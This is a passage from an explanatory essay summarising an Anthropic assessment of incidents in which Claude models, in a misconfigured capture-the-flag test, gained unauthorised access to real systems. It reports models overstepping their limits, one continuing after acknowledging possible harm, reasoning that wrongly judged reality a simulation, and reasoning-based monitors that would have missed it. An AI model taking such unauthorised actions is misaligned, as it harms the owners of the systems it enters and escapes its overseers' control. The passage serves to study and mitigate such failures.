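Asking is most important when the instructions are wrong. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examined four such cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The models were taking tests in which they had to find a hidden piece of information on a target computer. Their instructions said they had no internet access. The people running the tests believed this, but someone had misconfigured the test environment, and it was connected to real systems. The models gained unauthorised access to some of those systems during runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours.

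As on the Gettysburg, a false picture persisted even though better information was available, and in these tests the models themselves were receiving that information. In its written reasoning, one model, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly described the environment as a simulation despite clear signs that it was real. When Anthropic showed the same signs one at a time to other copies of the model, without the earlier part of the run, those copies were much more likely to interpret the signs as evidence of a real system. Something in the instructions or the long pursuit of the task had apparently biased the original model's reasoning.

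But a false belief doesn't fully explain what Mythos 5 did. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model more often acknowledged possible harm but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic had said in July that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. It now considers that claim too strong, because the claim relied on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. An agent's written reasoning is therefore a poor substitute for a freeze probe, which checks shared awareness directly in people.

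Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, partly because it had the same name as the fictional target. The instructions had not specified which systems the model was allowed to enter. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead significantly less often. Clear limits would probably have helped Opus 4.7, whereas Mythos 5 also needed to become more willing to stop.

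Newer models do better but are not yet reliable. In a simulated version of one test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, which may explain part of the improvement.

A second AI system monitoring the first may not catch the problem. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. People testing an agent in a simulated environment need to check the network connection themselves before the test starts. They can also instruct the agent to stop and ask if what it finds contradicts what they have told it. Anthropic's pre-release tests now include a misconfigured exercise with no permitted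 solution. Training an agent on such exercises and rewarding it for stopping to ask would be a form of perturbation training.
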